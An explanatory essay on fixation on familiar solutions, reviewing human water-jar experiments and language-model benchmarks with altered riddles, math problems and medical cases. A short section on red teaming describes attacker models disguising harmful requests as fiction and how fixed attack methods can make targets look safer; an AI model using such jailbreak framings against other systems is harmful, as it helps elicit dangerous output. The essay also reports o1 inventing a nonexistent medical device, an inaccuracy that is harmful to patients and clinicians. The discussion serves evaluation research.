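# Fixation on familiar solutions in language models and its consequences for red teaming

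## The Einstellung effect in people and what red teaming measures

The Einstellung effect is the tendency to keep using a known solution method when a simpler one exists or when the known one no longer works. *Einstellung* is German for attitude or setting, and psychologists also call the effect mental set. The psychologist Abraham Luchins gave the best-known demonstration in 1942, using arithmetic puzzles about jars of water. Researchers have since reported the effect in anagram solving, medicine and even expert chess.

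Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn methods from enormous numbers of worked examples, so they might behave in a similar way. This matters in practice because developers now use language models to test other language models. In red teaming, people or models deliberately probe a system to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses before others do. A tester that keeps to the attacks it knows could miss a weakness that a different approach would expose. Fixation here means this kind of behaviour in a person or a model, whatever its cause. Eighty years of experiments on people give a fairly good idea of what it takes to show fixation and how easy it is to wrongly conclude that one has shown it.

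### Luchins's water jars

Luchins gave people three unmarked jars of stated sizes, an unlimited supply of water and a target amount to measure out. In the first problem after a warm-up, jars A, B and C could hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice: 127 − 21 − 2×3 = 100. The next four problems use different numbers, but B − A − 2C solves them all, and by the end of them most people have learned the formula. *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set* (Sovansky and Ohlsson, 2016) reprints the full series.

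Then the series changes without notice. The jars hold 23, 49 and 3, and the target is 20. The formula still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so does A − C (23 − 3 = 20). A test problem that both the practised method and a simpler method solve is called a critical problem. After one more critical problem, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. Here the formula gives 42, and only A − C works. A test problem that the practised method fails on and a simpler method solves is called an extinction problem. The series ends with two more critical problems, which test whether people keep using the short method after they have had to find it.

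Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, a McGill University thesis, reports that in one of Luchins's studies of college freshmen, 77% of the answers to the first two critical problems used the long method. In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, a 1993 talk, Luchins recalled that a member of his thesis committee doubted effects of this size and concluded that "There must be something wrong with the research." Luchins reran the experiment in one of that professor's large classes and asked for a show of hands. Most of the students had used the long method, but the professor still suspected an uncontrolled variable.

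Another weakness of the 77% figure is that some people might choose the long method without any practice. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, settled this by including a comparison group that had no practice. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems before the test problems. The table gives the percentage of each group that succeeded on each measure.

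| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both early critical problems | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| Short method on both later critical problems | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

All but two of the 81 participants solved both early critical problems correctly, so nearly everyone who did not use the short method twice must have used the long one at least once. Roughly a quarter of the unpractised group did so, against nearly three-quarters of the group with five practice problems. Practice therefore accounts for a difference of about 49 percentage points, which is large but noticeably smaller than the raw rate of long answers. Crooks and McNeil found that flexibility clearly declined as practice increased, whereas Luchins had claimed that the amount of practice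 beyond a single problem made no difference. With about 14 people per group, however, the individual figures are noisy.

In the group given ten practice problems, nobody used the short method on both early critical problems, yet everyone solved the extinction problem immediately afterwards. They could evidently find A − C as soon as they needed it. Failures on the extinction problem became common only after 20 or 40 practice problems. A long answer to a critical problem is therefore weak evidence that the solver is stuck.

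It is less clear how much practice it takes to get people stuck. Sovansky and Ohlsson gave participants only the five classic practice problems, and 68% of those with low working memory capacity and 59% of those with high capacity solved the extinction problem. The same participants solved nearly all the other problems. But the experiment had no group without practice, so we cannot tell how many would have failed the extinction problem anyway.

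Luchins also had some groups write "Don't be blind" on their papers as a warning after the sixth problem, just before the critical problems began. According to secondary accounts, over half of the warned participants then used the simplest method. The warning did not mention any method, so the people it helped must have been able to find the simplest one once they looked. It did not help everyone, and some children apparently took the phrase as a few more words to remember.

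### When sticking to a method is reasonable

Shulman argued that someone who knows the formula well can finish a critical problem in a few seconds, and would probably take longer to stop, look and discover the shortcut. On this view, a long answer isn't always a mistake, because the practised solver saves effort by using the familiar method, even though the short one is simpler to state.

*Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, a later paper on the same problem, distinguishes forced switches, where the known method has stopped working, from optional switches, where it still works but alternatives exist. When the switch is optional, keeping the known method can be sensible, because searching for an alternative takes time and may fail. Critical problems test optional switching, and extinction problems test forced switching. Shulman describes a 1950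 experiment by Robert Harris in which stress made people more rigid on the extinction problem but did not increase the number of long answers on the critical one.

Telling people what counts as a good answer can weaken the objection. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, instructed participants to use the simplest and shortest solution. Participants who give a long answer have then broken an instruction and can't easily defend the answer as good enough. Without such an instruction, a critical problem measures a mixture of habit and indifference to length.

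### Doubts about what solvers are doing

The water-jar task is one of the classic tasks of the field, but Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson wrote in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set on the Water Jar Task* that researchers still had no clear consensus on which strategies people use. They identified several strategies and found that people who worked out a specific step-by-step procedure showed more mental set than people who relied on general rules of thumb.

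Sovansky and Ohlsson had earlier built a program to show how this might work. It first searches its memory for the steps that solved an earlier problem. If that fails, it chooses moves that bring the water level closest to the target, and as a last resort it picks jars partly at random. With room in memory for five steps, the program used the long formula on 90% of the first two critical problems. With room for only three, it could not store the four-step formula, so it always found the short one. Human participants with more working memory also tended to use the short method less, but the correlation was modest (−0.28), and people used the long method more than the program did, so the program explains at most part of the effect. It does show that a solver can seem blind to the shortcut because its memory is good.

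Some of the problems also have solutions other than the intended long and short ones. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese study that compares students at one university over fifteen years, lists two. B − 9C gives 100 in the first practice problem (127 − 27), and six fills of jar C give 18 in the second critical problem. An experimenter who sorts answers into "long" and "short" has to decide how to classify these. A written answer also doesn't show whether the solver recalled a formula or worked the problem out afresh.

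### Functional fixedness, anchoring and inability

Functional fixedness, a close relative of the Einstellung effect, is difficulty in seeing a new use for an object because of its usual use. The standard example is the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem. People receive a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and must fix the candle to a wall so that wax does not drip on the table below. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this when the box holds the tacks, and far more succeed when the tacks lie beside it. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) treats functional fixedness and mental set as related ideas, and the line between them is not always clear. But the candle problem requires no practised procedure, whereas people in the water-jar task use the jars in the ordinary way and persist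 with a sequence of steps.

Anchoring is easier to distinguish from the Einstellung effect because it shifts the value of an answer rather than the choice of method. In anchoring, a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it, even when the number is irrelevant. For example, someone who has just seen a high price may guess too high for the next item. In the water-jar series, the numbers change with every problem while the formula stays the same, so a pull towards earlier numbers would not produce the result.

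Plain inability causes the most trouble in practice because it can look identical to fixation. At Luchins's thesis defence, a sceptical professor presented contradictory results from a third-grade class. Luchins replied that the procedure had been different, and that most children in certain fourth-grade classes could not solve the problems at all. A child who cannot do the arithmetic will fail the extinction problem with or without a habit. Ellis and Reingold note that adults without the earlier experience solve such a problem quickly, so the difficulty must come from that experience.

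### What a test of fixation must include

These confusions suggest three requirements, which apply to a language model as much as to a student:

1. Proof that the solver can do the simpler method.
2. A comparison in which the habit is absent or nothing triggers it.
3. A critical problem or an extinction problem.

Showing that someone can use the better method rules out the fourth-grade case. Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, built such a check into their recruitment. They gave 129 Python programmers a short task and a list of functions, and invited only those who wrote the habitual code but ticked the better alternative as familiar. For example, a programmer might add up a list with a loop despite knowing Python's built-in sum function. Fifty-seven people qualified and 39 completed the experiment. Telling some of them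 to forget their earlier solutions while also changing the editor's colours was not enough to make them switch to the better code. The check is a good idea, but ticking a function's name is weaker proof than using it. A tester can get stronger proof from a language model by asking it to use the simpler method on an equivalent problem.

The right comparison depends on where the habit came from. A session habit is a preference for a method that arises from examples or earlier actions in the model's current context or stored memory. A tester can easily check for one by giving the model the same problem in a fresh start, a new attempt that carries over nothing from earlier attempts. The fresh start corresponds to the group given no practice problems. A trained-in habit, a preference for a method that a model acquired in training, is harder to check for because the tester can't get the same model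 without its training.

Ellis and Reingold faced the same difficulty with people, who cannot unlearn English. Their 60 participants had to make five-letter words from three central letters and two of three others. The central letters formed a familiar word in half of the trials and a meaningless string in the rest. Each puzzle appeared equally often in both forms across participants, with the same letters. Correct answers took 15.3 seconds on average when the centre was a word and 13.4 seconds when it was not, while accuracy hardly differed. The experiment varied only the trigger for a habit that was always present. A similar design should work for a model, provided the altered problem is no harder in other respects.

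A critical problem can show that a solver prefers the familiar method, but that preference counts as an error only if the instructions ask for the simplest method. An extinction problem shows whether the habit prevents the solver from finding the answer. Failure on an extinction problem is the stronger result, but only if the other two requirements are also met. Otherwise, it shows only that the solver got the problem wrong.

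### What red teaming measures

A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search shows only that these testers did not find one with these methods and this much effort. The methods matter because finding the best route sometimes depends on reframing, which means seeing the problem in a way that makes a different method available. In many tests, a language model called the attacker model plays the adversary and does the searching. Suppose it has succeeded by disguising harmful requests as fiction, and the target has since learned to refuse those requests. The attacker model now faces something like an extinction problem, and if it keeps writing fiction, the target will look safer than it is.

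Capability elicitation is the attempt to draw out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate it. If the model keeps trying a standard method that fails, and the testers do not think of another, they may record that the model lacks an ability when it has only missed an approach. Fixation can also affect an overseer, the person or system that judges whether a model's output is correct and acceptable. If the model has reframed the problem, an overseer who expects the familiar solution could reject a valid answer or fail to recognise a harmful one.

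## Experiments that change one detail of a familiar problem

Because nobody can remove a trained-in habit from a model, most experiments instead take a problem the model has probably seen many times in training and change one detail so that the familiar answer or method is no longer right. The original and the altered version form a matched pair. If a model solves the original and then gives the same answer to the altered version, fixation is an obvious explanation. But the altered version may also be ambiguous or harder, or the model may have recited the original answer from memory without being able to work out either problem.

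### Red herrings from a quiz show

In an early attempt, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) collected 618 "walls" from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. In these puzzles, contestants sort sixteen words into four groups of four. The show's writers plant red herrings, words that seem to belong together but don't. In one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro suggest historical figures, but Castro belongs with Chelsea and Canal Street in a group of gay villages.

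On a test set of 494 walls, GPT-4 completely solved 7 in its best run, while the show's contestants had solved 285. To find out how much the red herrings mattered, Alavi Naeini and colleagues built two easier versions of the test set. The first kept one group from each wall and took the other three from different walls, which removed most of the planned red herrings. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 went from 6 solved walls to 59, and from 239 correct groups to 595 out of 1,976. The second version replaced the groups with sets of synonyms from a dictionary database, and GPT-4 solved 471 walls.

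The shuffled walls are the better comparison because they keep the show's groups and so require roughly the same knowledge. The synonym walls remove the British trivia along with the red herrings. Even on the shuffled walls, GPT-4 missed about 70% of the groups, so lack of ability probably explains more of its failures than the red herrings do. It's also debatable whether this is the Einstellung effect, because a red herring is an attractive wrong answer inside the puzzle, whereas Luchins's participants persisted with a method they had learned beforehand.

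### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used much tighter comparisons. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, producing the "riddle riddles" of the title. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The traditional answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday is the day after Sunday.

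Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 items ten times, with no access to earlier attempts. The prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. One hundred adults at Princeton University each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

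| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Looking for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles. People tended to make the opposite mistake on genuine riddles and take them literally, but this pattern was weaker (57.6% of their errors).

Nearly all of the people in the study were apparently seeing these riddles for the first time, since the study excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, and this removed only 8 of 600 answers. Many of the riddles had probably appeared in the models' training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models are more rigid than people with the same experience. In Luchins's terms, the people resemble the group with no practice and the models resemble the practised group. People who had heard the joke about the horse many times might also give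 the familiar answer without thinking.

#### Did the models remember the riddles?

To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models could finish the riddle about an echo that begins "I speak without a mouth". The next table shows each model's recall and accuracy as percentages.

| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
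|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 98 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 75 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 74 | 51 |

Models that recalled more riddles did better on the genuine ones, but comparing individual riddles is more informative. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the original text, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. This pattern is consistent with a habit learned in training.

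Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered ones, compared with 78% for Claude. A model can evidently remember a riddle without giving the remembered answer. We can't tell from the experiment why the two models differed.

#### The change in scoring

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept a single answer to each item, but while coding the responses they found that some items had other valid answers. In the original puzzle, the cowboy could arrive just after midnight on Sunday, sleep and leave that morning, so his horse need not be called Sunday. In the altered version, where the man leaves on a Monday, the horse could still be called Sunday, which is strange but consistent. The researchers therefore made a more permissive scheme their main measure and put the strict results in an appendix.

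Changing the scoring after the data were in weakened the result, so there is less reason to suspect that the researchers chose the version that suited them. The estimated gap between genuine and altered riddles shrank from 2.65 to 2.37 on the log-odds scale for models, and from 2.19 to 1.68 for people. Under strict scoring, people solved 36.7% of the genuine riddles and 77.4% of the altered ones.

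The change also affects what the altered riddles measure. If the trick answer still works, the item is a critical problem, and strict scoring would penalize a model merely for preferring that answer. Permissive scoring counts it as correct, so the remaining errors are answers that don't fit the question. A model that fails half of the altered riddles under permissive scoring therefore shows more than a preference for the trick answer.

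Some items are still poor. The answer key gives December 25 as the end of Christmas, although many churches continue the season into January. Another item asks for the largest of a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. The original trick was to count the letters in the shapes' names, but "rectangle" also has the most letters, so the literal and trick answers are the same. The key also labels the main answers to five of the 30 genuine riddles as literal. I expect flaws like these to add noise, but they are unlikely to produce a gap of 34 percentage points, since people and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got more than 80% of the same altered items right.

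#### How well the riddles meet the three requirements

Most of the altered riddles are extinction problems, and the simpler method is usually trivial. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 can very likely work out which day follows Sunday. But Fascendini and colleagues didn't report asking the models the same questions in plain words, which would have shown whether the models could answer them outside a riddle.

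Plain wording would also provide a better comparison. The original riddle and its altered version both trigger the habit, so comparing them shows that the habit helps with the original and hurts with the altered version, but not how the models would have answered if the question hadn't looked like a riddle. The recall analysis partly addresses this, but it is a correlation across riddles that may differ in other ways.

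A more serious limit for 2026 is that, according to Fascendini and colleagues, no model used extended reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, and many current models can work with or without this step. Fascendini and colleagues switched it off for Qwen3.5 because its answers kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. If a default setting included some reasoning, their statement would be wrong for that model, which might matter for a result as unusual as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. No one seems to have published a repeat with reasoning deliberately switched on.

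### Extra conditions in mathematics problems

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that extended reasoning did not fix the problem, even though a model that writes out its steps has more chances to notice a changed detail. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 164 altered problems, of which 84 are from mathematics and 80 are versions of ten classic puzzles.

The mathematics half is a perturbed benchmark, a test made by modifying the questions of an existing one. Jang and colleagues took problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and from the hardest level of a set called MATH500. They had one language model propose five unusual conditions for each problem and another screen the results for contradictions, and then a person with mathematical training checked what was left. Only 84 of 1,100 proposals passed, so it is evidently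 difficult to change one condition of a mathematics problem without making it invalid.

In the problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, a pair of rabbits breeds every month, and the task is to count the pairs. An altered version makes the first pair permanently infertile, so the number never changes. One reasoning model interpreted "permanently infertile" as temporarily infertile and worked out the usual sequence. Another problem stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

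#### Two ways of measuring the habit

Jang and colleagues wanted to detect the old solution in the reasoning itself as well as in the final answer. For each problem they had two reference solutions, one for the original and one for the altered version. They split a model's reasoning into paragraphs, turned each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked which reference solution it resembled more. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution:

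S = (1/p) × Σ 1[sim(rᵢ, original) > sim(rᵢ, altered)]

Here p is the number of paragraphs, rᵢ is the i-th paragraph, and the bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 0.6.

Accuracy hardly changed while the ratio stayed below about 40%, but dropped sharply above that. In reasoning models, contamination also tended to grow as the reasoning went on. The measure is crude, because a paragraph that mentions the old solution in order to reject it could count as contaminated, and the two versions of a problem share much of their wording.

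The other measure, the perception-adjusted score, tries to separate fixation from misreading. A judging model reads the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and decides whether the reasoning shows a correct reading of the changed condition. The score is the percentage of attempts passing this check that also reach the right answer. If 12 of a model's 16 attempts pass and 6 of those 12 reach the right answer, the score is 6/12, or 50%.

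This helps because missing the word "infertile" is a different mistake from noticing it and explaining it away. But understanding the condition doesn't prove that a model can solve the problem.

#### Models with and without reasoning

The table compares perception-adjusted scores, in percentages, for models without and with extended reasoning. For DeepSeek, it compares two separately released models, V3 and R1. The others are single models that can run in either mode.

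| Model | Altered AIME, without | Altered AIME, with | Altered puzzles, without | Altered puzzles, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46 | 24 | 74 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 33 | 74 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 55 | 49 | 66 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 57 | 80 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 50 | 70 | 69 |

Every score is lower with reasoning, but the size of the drop varies. The altered AIME set has only 34 problems and margins of error of around seven points, so only the drop for Qwen3-235B is clear there. On the puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely dropped. Elsewhere in the results, however, the reasoning model o3-mini scored higher on the altered MATH500 problems than either of the non-reasoning OpenAI models in the comparison.

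Models that can run with or without reasoning provide the best evidence that the failures aren't simply due to inability. If Qwen3-235B answers a puzzle correctly more often without reasoning than with it, then it can solve at least some of the problems it fails with reasoning. This is fairly close to the proof that a test of fixation needs, though it would be stronger if Jang and colleagues had reported results for each problem.

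#### Were the altered problems just harder?

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original AIME problems and 30% of the altered ones. On MATH500, it solved 86% of the originals and 31% of the altered problems. By themselves, these gaps could mean that the new conditions made the problems harder, or that the model had memorised the originals.

A further experiment makes the first explanation less likely. Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models process, and made it answer at once. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 29% on the original AIME problems but rose from 30% to 51% on the altered ones. If the altered problems had merely been harder, cutting the reasoning short should have lowered accuracy on them too.

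Ambiguity may explain some of the failures. Many involve what Jang and colleagues call input distrust, in which the model treats part of the problem as the user's mistake and corrects it. They concede that this behaviour isn't inherently incorrect. People do mistype problems, and someone who receives a famous puzzle with one strange word in it may reasonably suspect an error. Jang and colleagues tried three versions of a hint that told the model to take the problem as written. The most effective version raised accuracy from 30% to 43% on the altered AIME problems and from 31% to 41% on the altered MATH500 problems. Like Luchins's warning "Don't be blind", the hint helped only in some cases. Some of the errors were therefore probably attempts to correct a supposed mistake, but most persisted despite the explicit instruction.

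The altered mathematics problems are extinction problems, because the old answer is wrong. A few of the puzzles are closer to critical problems. When a change left several valid answers, Jang and colleagues added an instruction to find the simplest one, so a long answer, even if valid, breaks a stated rule.

All of these results come from models released by early 2025, such as o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Apparently no one has published a rerun with newer models, and reasoning models have changed so much since then that the scores themselves are a poor guide to current systems.

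### Medical questions with a misleading cue

For newer reasoning models, the evidence comes from medicine, where the familiar answer is a standard diagnosis or treatment. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question resembles a routine case but contains a reason not to give the routine response. Some include a fact that rules out the obvious diagnosis. Others describe a patient whose test result is close to the usual treatment threshold but to whom that threshold doesn't apply, or leave out information a doctor would need. Just over half include seeking more data as an answer option.

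One question describes a patient who takes anticoagulants, which prevent clotting, and has become less alert. This combination normally suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still treated a haemorrhage as possible, when the correct choice was to ask for more of the patient's history. Another question involves a blood-pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual rule of rechecking a doubtful reading and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for measuring blood pressure on the forehead.

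Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 (50%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (50%) and o1 (48%). Several smaller medical models scored close to zero because their answers were off-topic, so their low scores are not evidence of fixation.

#### Why a wrong answer may not mean fixation

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out missing knowledge by keeping only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. But the questions don't have matched versions without the misleading cue. Without a version of the first question in which the patient has a brain, we can't tell whether GPT-4o would have reasoned well about an ordinary patient and was misled by the cue. The models did far better on a set of conventional clinical questions, but those differ from the new ones in many respects. Kim and colleagues acknowledge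 that, although physicians reviewed the questions' content, nobody has yet formally validated them as a measure of the Einstellung effect.

Another complication is that the prompts included worked examples from a collection of ordinary exam questions, to show the models how to reason step by step. Following conventional examples with an unconventional problem resembles Luchins's procedure, so some of the errors might come from a habit that the examples created within the session. The physicians had no equivalent warm-up. Running the questions again without the examples would be an easy way to check.

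The physicians' errors could mean that some questions are ambiguous or that some answers in the key are wrong. At least three of the five physicians disagreed with the key on 20 of the 100 questions. Over 15 attempts at each of these 20, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45%, consistently wrong on 40% and mixed on the rest. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced mixed results from everyone. That seems right for ambiguous questions, but an incorrect key would make a good solver look consistently wrong. The team also inspected the eight questions that both the physicians and the model clearly missed, and found no systematic flaws.

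#### A repeat with stronger reasoning models

*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reported that strong reasoning models now match human performance on the test. On the questions physicians most often missed, the five best models answered 55% to 70% correctly with high confidence. Shidara suggests that such models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people.

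The improvement is evidence that the older scores are out of date, but I'd be cautious about the comparison with people. Choosing the questions that physicians missed guarantees that the physicians score poorly on them, and some of those misses were presumably due to chance. Kim and colleagues had also put the questions online, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

### One changed fact about a patient

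*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses matched pairs, but on a much larger scale. The benchmark has 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case, which keeps most of the control's description but changes the evidence that separates the correct diagnosis from its closest alternative.

In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, trouble breathing, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Members of his family have had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case, he has also had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the trap case, he has had a deep vein thrombosis instead, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. His family history is unchanged and now suggests the wrong diagnosis. A baseline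 model diagnosed a pneumothorax in both cases.

#### The Bias Trap Rate

The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed control cases whose diagnosis the model repeats for the matching trap case. Suppose a model diagnoses 50 of 100 control cases correctly. In the 50 matching trap cases, it repeats the control diagnosis 25 times, gives the new correct diagnosis 15 times and names a third disease 10 times. Its Bias Trap Rate is 25/50, or 50%. Chen and colleagues also report the share of all pairs in which the model diagnoses both cases correctly, here 15/100, or 15%.

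These two figures are enough to work out what happened in every trap case that followed a correct control case. The table shows the results for some of the 15 language models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Control case correct | Then repeated the old diagnosis | Then gave the new correct diagnosis | Then named another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 61 | 20 | 19 |
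| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 46 | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41 | 43 | 28 | 29 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45 | 66 | 16 | 18 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15 | 37 | 21 | 42 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the more capable models have stronger expectations and are therefore easier to trap. I doubt this because of the last two columns of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a much lower Bias Trap Rate than GPT-5, but it found the new diagnosis no more often and named a third disease instead. The weak model Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate for the same reason. A low Bias Trap Rate can mean that a model follows the evidence, or just that its wrong answers are more varied.

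#### What synthetic near-ties can show

The descriptions come from DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated patient records. Chen and colleagues selected records in which the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its most likely alternative differed by less than half a percentage point. Language models then turned the records into first-person descriptions, rewrote the key evidence and voted on whether the new diagnosis was right. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%, so gross errors are unlikely. But the physicians didn't take the test themselves, so we don't know how often a doctor would be misled.

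The raw rates are hard to interpret because the cases were chosen to be near-ties. A solver that tossed a coin between the two leading diagnoses would get half of the control cases right and repeat the old diagnosis in half of the matching trap cases. Its Bias Trap Rate would be 50%, even though it had no habit of choosing the old diagnosis. The real models did lean towards the old diagnosis. GPT-5, for example, repeated it 52% of the time and switched correctly only 29% of the time. The gap between those two figures is better evidence of fixation than the 52% alone.

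This tendency could also have a simpler cause. A model that favours pneumothorax over embolism in young men will get the control case right and the trap case wrong. It sees the two cases separately, so it can't have learned anything from the first. Chen and colleagues found that the rates varied by disease and were high for some, such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions. A standing preference for a common diagnosis may well come from training, but it is a preference for an answer rather than a method.

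MedEinst also doesn't test whether a model that recognises the pneumothorax in the control case can recognise an embolism, as the trap case requires. A fair check would use only pairs in which the model can also diagnose the second disease in a typical patient. Without that check, MedEinst shows many wrong answers that suggest fixation, but not how many of them involve a simpler line of reasoning that the model had available and missed.

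#### Three kinds of failure

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they went wrong. Chen and colleagues sorted the trap errors of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three types. In blindness, the reasoning leaves out the decisive evidence, such as the man's earlier blood clot. In underthinking, the reasoning includes the clot, but the model gives the usual diagnosis without following up. In overthinking, the model makes up an explanation that fits the clot to a pneumothorax. This resembles the error of the model that treated permanently infertile rabbits as temporarily infertile.

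For GPT-5, the paper reports more than 35% blindness, 43% underthinking and 22% overthinking. It describes the last two as shares of the cases in which the model acknowledged the evidence, but the three figures add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of all the errors. GPT-5 itself classified the errors, and human experts agreed well with it on a sample. Written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer, so "blindness" here means only that the written reasoning doesn't mention the evidence.

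Chen and colleagues then built a system around Qwen3-32B to prevent these failures. It lists the patient's symptoms before considering a diagnosis, looks up evidence that would distinguish the possible diagnoses, and penalises any whose expected signs are absent. It also draws on corrected examples from 853 training cases. The Bias Trap Rate fell from 43% to 34%, and accuracy on the control cases rose from 40% to 69%. Among pairs where the control diagnosis was right, the share with a correct trap diagnosis rose only from 29% to 35%. The system therefore seems to have improved ordinary diagnosis more than the ability to revise a diagnosis when the case changes.

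## Experiments that build up a habit during a session

Luchins created the habit in his participants himself, so he knew exactly what they had practised. An experimenter can do the same with a language model by putting worked examples or earlier tasks in its context before the test problem. For comparison, the experimenter can give the model the same problem in a fresh context, without those examples or tasks.

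An early experiment in January 2025 tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o for mental sets by comparing their answers with and without worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised accuracy and left the number of reasoning steps unchanged. This is weak evidence for a mental set, because a model stuck on a long method should take more steps on a critical problem, and a model stuck on a broken method should fail an extinction problem more often. One would expect the same results if the examples simply helped.

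Examples can also do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copied steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from a worked example that only shared wording with the new question. Examples can worsen play in matrix games too. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024) tested an even simpler habit by giving models multiple-choice examples whose answer was always A, then a test question whose answer was B. However, a model that wrongly picks A has followed a pattern in the answers rather than a method for solving problems.

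### Solved puzzles in memory

Nobody seems to have published a test of language models on the water-jar series itself. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. It tests how stored memories affect later answers. In one item, the history contains a puzzle in which the model must make 24 from 6, 8, 6 and 8. The solution uses ordinary arithmetic, (6 × 8) / (8 − 6). The new puzzle uses 0, 2, 2 and 8, which cannot make 24 by ordinary arithmetic. The model can solve it with the factorial of zero, written 0!, which equals 1, because 8 × (2 + 2 − 0!) = 24.

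Without the history, the model found this solution. With the history, it kept to ordinary arithmetic and wrote (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0 = 24, which is false. This is close to an extinction problem, and the run without the history shows that the model could solve it. The model could reasonably have inferred from the earlier solution that only the four basic operations were allowed, as in the usual version of the game, but then it should have answered that the puzzle was impossible.

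The benchmark has 350 items in which a strategy that worked earlier no longer fits. Including the full history in the context lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score on these items from 71% to 44%, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 63% to 51%. The scores average a judging model's marks for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency, so they are not the share of puzzles solved.

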